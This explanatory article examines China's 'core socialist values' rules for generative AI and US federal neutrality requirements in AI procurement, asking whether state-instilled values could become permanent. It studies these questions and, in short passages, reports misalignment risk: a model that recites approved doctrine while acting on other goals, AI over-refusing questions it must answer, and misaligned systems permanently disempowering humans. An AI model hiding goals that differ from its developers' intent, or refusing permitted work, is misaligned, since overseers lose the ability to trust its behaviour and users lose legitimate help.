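# State ideological requirements on AI and whose political values could become permanent

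## How a government can shape an AI's values, and what would make them permanent

State ideological requirements on AI are legal or contractual demands about the political values that an AI system expresses or acts on. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China to “Uphold the Core Socialist Values”. In the United States, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the Office of Management and Budget, requires federal agencies' contracts for language models to specify that the models be “neutral, nonpartisan tools”. The Chinese rule is a content mandate, which names values or claims a model must uphold or avoid, while the American rule is a neutrality mandate, which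 requires a model to favour no political side.

A later government can repeal both measures, and the American memorandum lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it. The larger worry is that if AI systems come to hold a great deal of power, they might go on governing people by the values a state instilled in them, long after the rule and its drafters are gone. Whether that could happen depends partly on how a political demand gets into a model and how hard it is to remove.

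### Where a political demand can enter a language model

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a large language model learns by predicting the next word across a vast body of text, much of it from the web. The model picks up facts, turns of phrase and attitudes from this text, so whoever influences the text has some influence over what the model later writes. A government can order developers to use certain text. It can also influence the text without giving developers any orders, by controlling what the press prints.

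Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced the effect of press control in China. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping, then looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread across the web, so a developer who blocked only official domains would miss most of them.

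Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model by retraining copies of Llama 2 13b, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are published, so that others can run and retrain it). They gave the copies extra pre-training on government-scripted news, on unscripted news from state-controlled outlets about the same topics and dates, or on a random sample of other Chinese web text. All three kinds of text made answers in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government, and scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on scripted news answered no and described a people's democracy. Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text before the experiment, so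 the same number of articles would presumably have less effect on a model trained on a lot of it.

Values that enter this way are the hardest to remove. Waight and colleagues point to research suggesting that a developer can't easily remove the effect of particular training text without damaging the model. The alternatives are to train the model further to counteract that effect, or to start again at full cost with different text. Filtering the text before training is easier. The makers of TildeOpen, a European model, filtered Russian-language material because, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains, Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's account of certain topics, so what remains on the web is lopsided. That was also a political judgement about training text, and a defensible one. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies state media from that many countries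 in training collections, which suggests that a careful developer would face many more such judgements.

After pre-training, the developer trains the model to answer and behave in chosen ways, a stage called post-training. The model usually learns first to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then from pairs of answers in which a rater has marked one as better (preference optimisation). Political demands can affect the examples or the instructions given to the people who write and rate answers.

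In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how each stage of training changes a model's values. They put 550 value-laden questions on 11 topics to small Llama and Qwen models at intervals during training, drew five answers to each, and used GPT-4o to classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning caused most of the change, and did so early. The effect also depended on the dataset, even though neither of the two described here was chosen to teach a view of immigration. One Llama model became 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration when trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, and the shift was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. The same model hardly moved towards neutrality when trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic tasks, but became 15 points more supportive of immigration.

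Standard preference optimisation changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues think this is because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets tend to express the same values, so the model gets no signal to shift. They call the resulting drift minimal, which fits most of their figures, though one algorithm raised the supportive share of answers on climate change by 27 points. When they built a dataset whose paired answers differed in values, preference optimisation could shift the model's values. A regulator who wanted a model to take a particular line would presumably ask for data of that kind.

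Post-training is easier to reverse than pre-training, because anyone who has the model's parameters can run another round of it. It is less clear how completely a second round would overwrite the first, because Bhatia and colleagues began with models that had had no post-training. Some of a model's behaviour can also pass to models distilled from it, which learn from its output. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, notes that this happens with the censorship-like behaviour of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

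The remaining entry points don't change the model's parameters. A system prompt is a set of written instructions that the operator places before every conversation, and the operator can change its politics by editing a paragraph. An output filter is a separate program that inspects questions or answers and blocks some of them. The operator can switch it off, and a user who runs an open-weight model on their own machine bypasses it entirely.

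It can be hard for a user to tell which of these methods is being used. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes three cases: the application returns an error and no answer, the model repeats a stock refusal, or the model answers but leaves out something important. An error suggests a filter. An omission could come from the training text, the post-training or the system prompt, and the user has little evidence to tell which.

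Both governments' documents address all these ways of shaping a model, but they do so differently. The Chinese measures set rules for training data and the people who label it, and require a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating it and correct the model, for example by retraining. Vought's memorandum lets agencies ask vendors for information about pre-training, post-training, system prompts and filters. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation risks losing the contract.

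A model can acquire a political slant without a government requiring it. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes bias that a model inherits from its training text from restrictions that companies impose because a government compels them. Waight and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, an American model, answered political questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English, although no Chinese ministry supervised its training. If a Chinese model gives the same answer, the cause may be regulation, text from the web, or both. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* makes a similar point about a developer's home region, which affects the training text, the languages a model supports and the moderation of its answers. Developers disclose too little for outsiders to separate these influences confidently.

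### Speech, action and the institution behind the model

The experiments described so far all measure what models say. Bhatia and colleagues, for instance, treat a model's values as hidden and infer them from the stances it takes when asked. That is a sensible way to compare two versions of a chatbot, but it doesn't show what the model would favour when it acts.

Suppose a ministry uses a model to rank grant applications. The model might recite the ministry's doctrine perfectly but rank the applications on unrelated criteria. A filter might keep the model silent on every political question while its rankings still favour one party's supporters. A developer who trained the model only on question-and-answer examples might never notice either problem. Researchers call the general problem misalignment, meaning that an AI's actual goals differ from those its developers intended. A state's censors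 are no better able than anyone else to rule it out by reading transcripts.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers institutions in which AI systems perform every task the institution needs to survive, including those that now depend on human loyalty. Such an institution's goals would depend on who could give it orders and how it settled disputed cases, as well as on the leanings of its individual models. It might check its AI systems against one another and retrain those that strayed. Its models might also give perfectly socialist or perfectly neutral answers while the institution worked to keep a single leader in office. The claim that values could become permanent is about institutions of this kind, so a survey of chatbot answers is weak evidence for it.

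### Superintelligence and lock-in

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Value lock-in means that one set of values governs the future and nothing can displace it. People often discuss the two together, but they are separate ideas. Forethought's argument that lock-in is feasible assumes only artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Superintelligence matters here mainly because it might give its holder power over everyone else.

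Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say a feature of the long-term future becomes locked in when a very well-informed observer, who had been really uncertain how it would turn out, would now give far fewer outcomes more than a trivial chance. Global value lock-in happens when powerful actors, who might previously have adopted any of many different values, all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to adopt values outside it. "Ever" can mean until civilisation ends, but they also count lock-in that ends sooner if it lasts at least millions of years and greatly affects how good the future is.

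A policy or political order can persist for a long time without being locked in. Forethought takes an example from the geographer Jared Diamond, in which Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns for a long period while it was isolated, then took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The policy lasted, but an outside power could still end it. A political order that has stood for centuries may likewise have survived only because nothing strong enough to end it has come along yet. Lock-in requires the chance of change to have become very small. It can also happen without a long period of persistence. Human extinction, for example, would count as a lock-in event on the day it occurred.

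The philosopher Toby Ord uses a different test in his book *The Precipice* (2020), where lock-in means that key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid that wording because it raises the question of who is supposed to be able to change things. For example, if a society is run by AI systems that could rewrite their own values but were built never to want to, it is unclear whether change is possible. Their definition avoids this problem because it depends only on how likely change is. They admit the drawback that a hasty ruler who freezes today's opinions and a thoughtful society that has argued for centuries and remains open to argument can both count as locked in, if neither is in fact likely to change.

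Their definition is also broader than the everyday idea of one creed ruling the world. Two rival powers with different values could together meet it, as long as neither would ever change and no third kind of power could arise.

A procedure can be locked in as well as a doctrine. An institution could be stable against everything except a few kinds of change that it accepts, such as change by democratic vote. The procedure for making changes would then be permanent, and people who dread a permanent ideology may well want that.

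### Four links

The argument that a national rule on AI could settle political values for good is a chain of four claims:

1. A state's rule shapes the values of a model.
2. That model, or a successor that inherits its values, becomes the first superintelligence.
3. Whoever holds the superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on every rival.
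4. The values then stay fixed.

All four claims have to hold, so their joint probability is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of each later claim given the ones before it. To use made-up numbers, if each of these probabilities is 80%, the joint probability is about 41%, and if each is 50%, it is about 6%. If any of them is zero, the joint probability is also zero.

The links also need different kinds of evidence. Experiments can test the first, at least for what a model says. The second depends partly on which systems the rules cover. The Chinese measures exempt companies and research bodies that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, while Vought's memorandum encourages but does not require agencies to apply its principles to national security systems. So the first superintelligence could appear inside a laboratory or a security agency where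 neither rule applied. Even a model that did comply would have to pass its values on to a successor, which might have different training text, post-training and system prompt. The third link is a question about power, and the wording of a rule does not help answer it.

For the fourth link in the chain, Forethought argues that lasting stability is technically feasible, but says that its main subject is feasibility, not likelihood. The chain also requires that lasting stability be likely and that the values that last be the ones the state originally wrote down, which is a stronger condition than lock-in of some kind.

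Because of that last condition, a break in the chain would be only limited comfort. If a rule doesn't shape the first superintelligence, something else will, perhaps the developer's preferences or an unnoticed flaw in training. Forethought warns that if people keep building more capable AI without learning to control its aims, the result could be permanent human disempowerment, with misaligned systems in charge. In that case, neither the state's values nor anyone else's would have become permanent.

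## China's rule that AI must uphold core socialist values

The Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Seven government bodies issued them, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and the Ministry of Public Security. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to uphold the core socialist values and not to generate content that Chinese law prohibits. Its examples of prohibited content are incitement to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, harm to national security or the nation's image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information". The rest of the article covers discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and accuracy, which also concern regulators in many other countries.

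The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, through a chat window or a programming interface. Article 2 exempts work that isn't offered to that public, so a bank can run a model for its own staff, and a laboratory can train one, without meeting Article 4. The exemption is less useful to a company that hopes to launch a product later, because the pre-launch assessment covers the training data and the work of the people who labelled it.

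Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The measures don't define the phrase, but a general chatbot that millions of people ask about the news presumably qualifies. During an inspection, a provider must explain where its training data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how its algorithms work. Penalties come mostly from older laws on cybersecurity and data. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue a warning or order a correction, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. If a service based outside the mainland breaks the rules, China's national internet regulator can have other agencies take technical measures against it, which presumably means blocking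 it.

### What changed from the draft

The regulator's first version, a draft published on 11 April 2023, was stricter because it applied the requirement to the output itself. In the translation by Stanford University's DigiChina project, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), generated content "shall reflect the Socialist Core Values". Hong Kong Free Press' *China seeks to regulate AI technology, demands content reflect core socialist values* (2023) translates the same Chinese verb, *tixian*, as "embody". Read literally, the requirement would apply even to a recipe or a page of computer code.

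The final text requires the people who provide and use the service to uphold the values, and it lists content they must not generate. A chatbot can obey those prohibitions by leaving material out, whereas the draft would have required it to include something.

Other changes loosened the requirements on developers. The draft applied to research and development as well as to public services, and it required a security assessment from every provider that served the public. It required generated content to be "true and accurate", while the final measures require effective steps to make it more accurate. It banned content that might upset the economic or social order, which the final list omits. If a model produced forbidden content, the draft gave its provider three months to prevent a repeat through further training or similar methods. The final measures still require correction but set no deadline,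 and they drop the draft's fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

### The twelve values

The Interim Measures name the core socialist values without listing them. The list comes from the Chinese Communist Party. Hu Jintao, then its general secretary, set out twelve values in his report to the Party's 18th National Congress in November 2012, and Party guidance the following year sorted them into three groups:

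- for the nation: prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony
- for society: freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law
- for the individual: patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship

In 2018 an amendment added the core socialist values to China's constitution.

The words for most of the core socialist values would draw few objections in Washington or Brussels, but they give very little guidance on what a chatbot should answer. Someone has to decide what "democracy" means before anyone can judge an answer about it right or wrong, and in China the Party claims that role.

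### How the standards turn the values into tests

A company can't test a chatbot for "harmony", so engineers work from technical standards. TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published the first, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (TC260-003), in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed, taking effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei helped draft both documents, and DeepSeek helped draft the second.

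GB/T marks a standard as recommended rather than compulsory, but companies have good reason to follow this one. The 2024 document told providers to assess themselves against its tests and submit the report when they filed. The 2025 standard is meant to support filing, testing and evaluation, and officials can use it as a reference when they judge a service.

Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups. Eight involve content that violates the core socialist values, nine involve discrimination, five involve commercial wrongdoing, and seven involve violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

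The eight risks in the first group closely follow the prohibitions in Article 4. They include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image and separatism, but also pornography and terrorism. The list does not include any of the twelve values as something to measure, so for the purpose of the tests, a model upholds the core socialist values if it avoids these eight kinds of content. An answer can pass without containing anything patriotic. The 2024 document included an instruction for providers to guide their models towards positive content, but no test for this, and the 2025 standard does not include the instruction.

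To run the tests, a company needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it should update at least once a week. The list needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in the core-values group and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. The other three groups have no minimum, which suggests the drafters gave them lower priority. The company also needs classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, to detect all 31 risks.

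It then writes three banks of questions, which it should update at least once a month:

- The first bank tests the content of answers. It has at least 2,000 questions, with 50 or more for each risk in the core-values and discrimination groups and 20 or more for each of the others.
- The second has at least 500 questions that the model must refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the core-values and discrimination groups.
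- The third has at least 500 questions that the model must not refuse. These cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

The third bank contains questions the model must answer. A chatbot that declined every question about China would produce hardly any forbidden content, but it would be useless and would fail this test. The drafters want the model to discuss the political system and to do so acceptably. A company that makes a specialised model, such as a coding assistant, can leave Chinese history out of this bank, but it must then add the topic to the questions the model must refuse.

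The pass marks in the 2025 standard are as follows.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before collection and again afterwards | No fixed size | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
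| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The pass mark is 96% for the manual check of training data and 90% for a chatbot's answers, though some press accounts mistakenly apply the 96% figure to answers. The 2024 document has the same pass marks.

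In 2024 the pass marks were requirements, while the sizes of the keyword list and question banks were recommendations. In 2025 most of these numbers moved to an appendix marked "for reference", but the 90% mark for answers stayed in the main text as a requirement.

The standard applies its test of answers to what the model itself produces, before any other processing, so a company can't make a failing model pass by filtering its answers. It has to change the model, and the standard suggests further training on examples that staff have labelled for safety. A company that follows the standard will therefore try to train the political requirement into the model's parameters, and anyone who copies the model will also copy the effects of that training.

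### From a question bank to a public launch

Suppose a small company wants to launch a text-only Chinese-language chatbot. The thresholds in this example come from the standards, but the other numbers are invented.

To choose its data, the company first samples 1,000 pages from a web forum. It finds illegal or unhealthy content on 62 of them, or 6.2%, so it can't use the forum. A news archive has such content on 21 of 1,000 sampled pages, so the company collects the archive, samples it again and then filters everything it has gathered. Its staff read 4,000 random items from the filtered data and accept all but 120, or 97%. Software checks a tenth of the data and accepts 98.5% of it, and both rates are high enough to pass.

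Next, the company trains the people who label examples for the model, tests them on the relevant laws and dismisses those who fail. A reviewer approves every example that concerns safety. The company could avoid much of this work by building on another company's model, but the 2024 document allowed only base models already filed with the authorities.

Meanwhile, other staff write the question banks. They draw 1,000 of the 2,000 questions about content and put them to the model. Human checkers find 130 unacceptable answers, so the model scores 87% and fails. The company trains it further on labelled examples and draws another 1,000 questions. This time the checkers find 60 unacceptable answers, for a score of 94%, and a software check gives a similar result.

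Now the company tests refusals. The model declines 291 of the 300 questions it must refuse, or 97%, which is enough. But it also declines 27 of the 300 it must answer, or 9%, which is too many. Because of the extra training, it won't even explain how the National People's Congress works. The company adds examples of acceptable answers and trains the model again. Wrongful refusals drop to 12, or 4%. The new training might have worsened the earlier results, so a careful company would rerun those tests too.

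Under the 2024 procedure, the company then writes a report that marks each clause of the document as met, unmet or not applicable, with evidence. The company's legal representative, the head of the assessment and the head of its legal part all sign the report. The company submits it with its filing and launches after completing the formalities.

After launch, the company must check what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden material. The 2024 document set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, while the 2025 standard lets each company choose a number and announce it. Staff must monitor the service and keep up with national policy. If policy changes, they can add new keywords within a week and new questions within a month without an amendment to the standard. A major update to the model requires a fresh assessment.

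These tests leave a company some room for error. With the minimum numbers, 400 of the 2,000 questions about content concern the core-values group. A random draw of 1,000 would include about 200 of them, so a model could answer half of those unacceptably and still score 90% if it made no other mistakes. The refusal test is much stricter, because the model may answer only 15 of the 300 questions it is supposed to decline. A sensible company wouldn't rely on either margin, because Article 9 of the Interim Measures makes providers responsible as producers of the content, and a passing score is no defence if an unacceptable answer spreads online.

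A larger uncertainty is how thoroughly companies carry out these requirements. They write their own test questions and may grade the answers themselves or hire an outside assessor. In its note to the translation, CSET doubts whether the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, citing cutthroat competition and the rapid release of new models in China. The thresholds show what a compliant company would do, but only tests can show how a particular chatbot behaves.

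### The requirement in other AI rules

Chinese rules on algorithms included the core socialist values before ChatGPT existed. Article 1 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), which governs recommendation algorithms, lists promoting the values as one of its purposes. The same words appear in Article 1 of the agency's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), on synthetic media such as generated voices and faces. The Interim Measures turned that purpose into a duty for anyone who offers or uses generative AI.

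The newest rules to repeat the requirement cover AI companions and similar services. Five departments issued interim measures on human-like interaction in April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. According to the legal journal Just Security, they apply to services for the Chinese public that simulate a person's personality and way of thinking and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Ordinary customer service and question-and-answer tools are exempt. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, Article 8 forbids providers from generating content that violates the core socialist values, and separately forbids promoting "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own.

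The December 2025 draft of these measures also required training datasets to be "consistent with socialist core values and reflect excellent traditional Chinese culture". Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* called translating this into concrete compliance measures a major challenge. The 2025 standard offers a way to count pages that contain forbidden material, but companies have no comparable way to count pages that reflect excellent traditional culture.

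A state benchmark may eventually provide a common measure for models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which belongs to the industry ministry, began recruiting companies and experts in July 2026 to help build one. The benchmark will score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and will cover 31 risks in five categories. The 2025 standard, which the same centre helped to draft, has the same number of risks and categories, so the benchmark probably uses the same list.

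If officials ran such a benchmark themselves, a company could no longer choose which questions its model faced. "Value alignment" is a separate heading from "content safety", which might mean that the centre plans to test whether models express approved values as well as whether they avoid forbidden content. The reported notice doesn't define "value alignment", though, and in July the centre was still looking for partners.

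China's lawmakers have not put all these rules into a single AI statute. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey published in April 2026, describes departmental regulations and lesser documents for particular uses of AI, which rest on general laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), by other lawyers at the same firm, adds trial rules on ethics review, which ten departments issued on 2 April, and a draft measure on digital humans from the same spring. Departments can revise such rules much faster than a legislature can revise a statute. The Interim Measures went from published draft to final text in about three months.

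### The official case and the main criticism

The stated aims of the Interim Measures are to promote the healthy development of generative AI, to preserve national security and the public interest, and to protect people's lawful rights. Article 3 gives development and security equal weight and provides for "tolerant and cautious" regulation. Most of the changes between the draft and the final text reduced the burden on companies, which suggests that officials were serious about development.

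The ideological requirement also fits the way China already regulates the internet. A company that generates content for the public has the duties of a content producer, so from the government's point of view a chatbot shouldn't publish what a website may not. Cai, who covered the debate over the draft for the *South China Morning Post* in 2023, reported that a Tsinghua University academic said the technology posed technical, economic, social and political risks to China.

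Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, offers a fuller defence by comparing the draft rules on AI companions with laws in New York and California. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) describes the American approach as treating AI as a value-neutral tool. Users decide what relationship to have with it and bear the consequences, and the law steps in only for extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach, in Xin's account, starts from the user's vulnerability. It treats the relationship as part of wider social ties and shared values, and therefore calls for designers to build values into the system.

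This argument has some merit. A company that trains a companion chatbot will give it some values whether it intends to or not, and a lonely teenager has little power to negotiate them. Much of the 31-item list would also be uncontroversial almost anywhere, since few people want a chatbot that leaks personal data or recruits for terrorists.

But the argument only supports designing AI with some values. It doesn't show that the state should choose them or that they should protect the state. The main criticism of the Chinese rule is that it treats political disagreement as a safety hazard. "Harming the national image" is on the same list as terrorism and pornography. A true account of a famine or a massacre can harm a nation's image, and the wording of that item doesn't exempt true statements. The standards require companies to make answers more accurate, but the measure of accuracy is agreement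 with scientific common sense and "mainstream perception". When the authorities have kept a historical question out of the press for decades, they have partly shaped the mainstream perception of it.

Vagueness makes this worse, because a company that can't tell where criticism of a policy ends and harm to the national image begins will tend to train its model to avoid even criticism that might be allowed. The bank of questions that a model must answer limits outright refusals, but it doesn't protect answers that criticise the government, since a model can pass every test by giving the official account in reply to all 300 of those questions.

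## United States directives on ideology in AI the government buys

Federal directives on AI and ideology in the United States set conditions on the models that agencies buy, and a developer that doesn't want federal business can ignore them. The country has no counterpart to Article 4 of China's Interim Measures. The directives have reversed direction once, when the presidency changed hands in January 2025.

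### From equity to neutrality

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. One of its eight principles was that AI policy should advance equity and civil rights. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned this into instructions for agencies in memorandum M-24-10, issued in March 2024. When agencies used AI that affects people's rights, for example in hiring or benefits, they had to assess its effect on equity and fairness and reduce any discrimination they found. In September 2024, OMB issued a second memorandum, M-24-18, on AI that agencies buy.

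These rules were about how a system treats people. An agency could have met them with a model that never discussed politics, so they were at most a much weaker ideological requirement than China's. Supporters regarded them as ordinary civil-rights enforcement. Opponents saw equity as a contested political aim, especially where it meant evening out results between racial groups, and objected to the government spreading it through contracts.

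President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and gave OMB 60 days to revise the two memoranda. OMB issued replacements on 3 April. Trump's order didn't define ideological bias and placed no duty on vendors.

Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", which it calls truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, quotes its demand for tools that do not manipulate responses "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. DEI is the order's main example of what agencies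 should keep out, and the order names no dogma associated with the political right. Less than two years earlier, equity had been a stated aim of federal AI policy.

### The budget office's memorandum, clause by clause

Vought's memorandum of 11 December 2025 (M-26-04) gives OMB's instructions for applying the order. It repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI".

Under the first principle, a model must be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis. It must prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

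Under the second principle, a model must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool, and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into its outputs. The word "intentionally" excludes any slant that a model accidentally picks up from its training text, though the first principle might still apply if the slant made answers inaccurate.

The second principle also has an exception for judgments that the user asks for or can readily see. A civil servant can ask for the best case for a tax cut and get one. A vendor could presumably keep a political judgment in its model if it disclosed the judgment clearly enough, such as in a published system prompt. The neutrality rule is partly a transparency rule, because the executive order directed OMB to let vendors comply through this kind of disclosure.

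Every agency that invites bids for a language model must ask the vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which summarises its training, known risks and test results
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way to report answers that violate the principles, for which an ordinary inbox is enough

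An agency can ask the vendor for more information if the planned use calls for it, and the memorandum suggests that a public chatbot might call for it. The vendor may then have to describe the training steps that affect accuracy, the instructions in the system prompt, the kinds of output its filters block and its own tests for bias. One such test uses pairs of prompts on political topics, such as the same question about a politician from each party. The memorandum advises agencies to avoid demanding a model's parameters where possible.

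Two of the optional questions let an agency ask what training took place outside the United States and whether the developer changed the model to comply with "any regulation from a government other than the U.S. Federal Government". If asked, a company that had trained a model to pass China's refusal tests would have to disclose that. The wording also covers changes made to comply with European Union rules or an American state's law on algorithmic discrimination. The answer doesn't disqualify the model, but the agency can use it to decide what to examine.

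The memorandum specifies which documents a vendor must hand over, and each agency decides whether they show compliance. Unlike the Chinese standards, it sets no tests or pass marks.

These terms go into every new contract for a language model. Where practicable, agencies should also add them to an existing contract before extending it. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies and give staff a way to report violations.

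A vendor that refuses to correct a violation faces termination for default, and under the executive order it also pays to decommission the system. Agencies are supposed to label the requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so a vendor that falsely certified its model as neutral might also be sued under the False Claims Act. The act allows the government to recover triple damages from a contractor that knowingly makes a false statement material to a claim for payment.

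The memorandum exempts national security systems and AI that a contractor happens to use for its own paperwork. It calls for agencies to check models under a free open-source licence for compliance, but doesn't require the contract terms for them. Agencies can decide whether to apply the principles to image generators and other AI that isn't a language model.

The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless it is extended. The executive order has no expiry date, so its instruction would remain in force until a president revoked it, even if the memorandum expired.

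### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that many other agencies buy through, so its standard terms reach much of the federal market. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) dates GSA's first draft of an AI clause to January 2026. A second draft followed on 6 March, a third on 17 June, and the version now in use took effect on 19 October.

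The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was stricter than OMB's memorandum. It again named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as a dogma, and it left out the exception for judgments that users ask for or can see. Read literally, it would have stopped a contractor from deliberately building a tool that wrote one-sided arguments on request. Contractors would also have had to agree in advance to carry out, as far as possible, any OMB directive on AI issued during the contract.

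GSA also reserved the right to test models at any time with its own benchmarks. The tests could look for bias, untruthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase the draft didn't define. It might cover a remark about inequality that a chatbot adds to an answer about tax brackets. GSA didn't have to show contractors the questions or the method.

The March draft also required contractors to license their systems "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the systems from refusing a task because of the company's "discretionary policies". It specified that this didn't require anyone to retrain a model or alter its parameters. Since developers train many refusals into the parameters, the ban would mainly have affected separate filters, system prompts and contract terms.

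Industry objected to the draft clause. A legal analysis on LexBlog (2026) listed the terms on unbiased AI among the draft's ambiguities and noted that the clause would override commercial terms the government had already accepted. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), whose members sell to the government, warned that unnecessary burdens could drive companies out of the federal market and leave agencies less secure. The June draft pulled back from the "any lawful" licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It kept the language on unbiased AI, which several commenters then criticised.

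GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and softened the clause again. It issued the new version as a class deviation, which departs from GSA's own regulations and serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. The table compares the March draft with the October version, as described in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* and by MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

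| Subject | March 2026 draft | Version in force from 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | No "ideological dogmas" and no deliberate partisan judgments | Mostly gone |
| Accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to make the system truthful | "Reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model for accuracy |
| Government tests | Bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors | The same |
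| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Cost of removing a system after termination for cause | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Contractor pays no more than 25% of the affected order |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Contractors must use American systems as much as possible |
| Changes to disclose | Those made for any government except the US federal one, or for a commercial standard | Those made for a foreign government |
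| "Any lawful" use and the ban on refusals | Included | Absent from both news accounts |

The clause has dropped most of the duty to be neutral but kept the test for ideological content, so GSA can test for content that the clause no longer clearly forbids. GSA can also suspend a model without waiting for a test result, so a contractor that wants to keep its federal customers still has reason to worry about what the test might find.

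The October clause probably omits the "any lawful" term, though this is less certain. GSA retreated from the term in June, and neither FedScoop nor MeriTalk mentions it among the clause's terms. A revived right to override company policies would have been news, but press summaries can leave out parts of a long contract.

### The Pentagon's templates

OMB's memorandum remained in force despite the softer GSA clause, and the Pentagon soon applied the original principles in full. On 20 October 2026, John Tenaglia, who directs its contracting policy, sent acquisition leaders three templates, one for choosing which documents to request, one with wording for the invitation to bid, and one with contract terms. Harper reports that Tenaglia called compliance with the White House directives mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the language to its own purchases.

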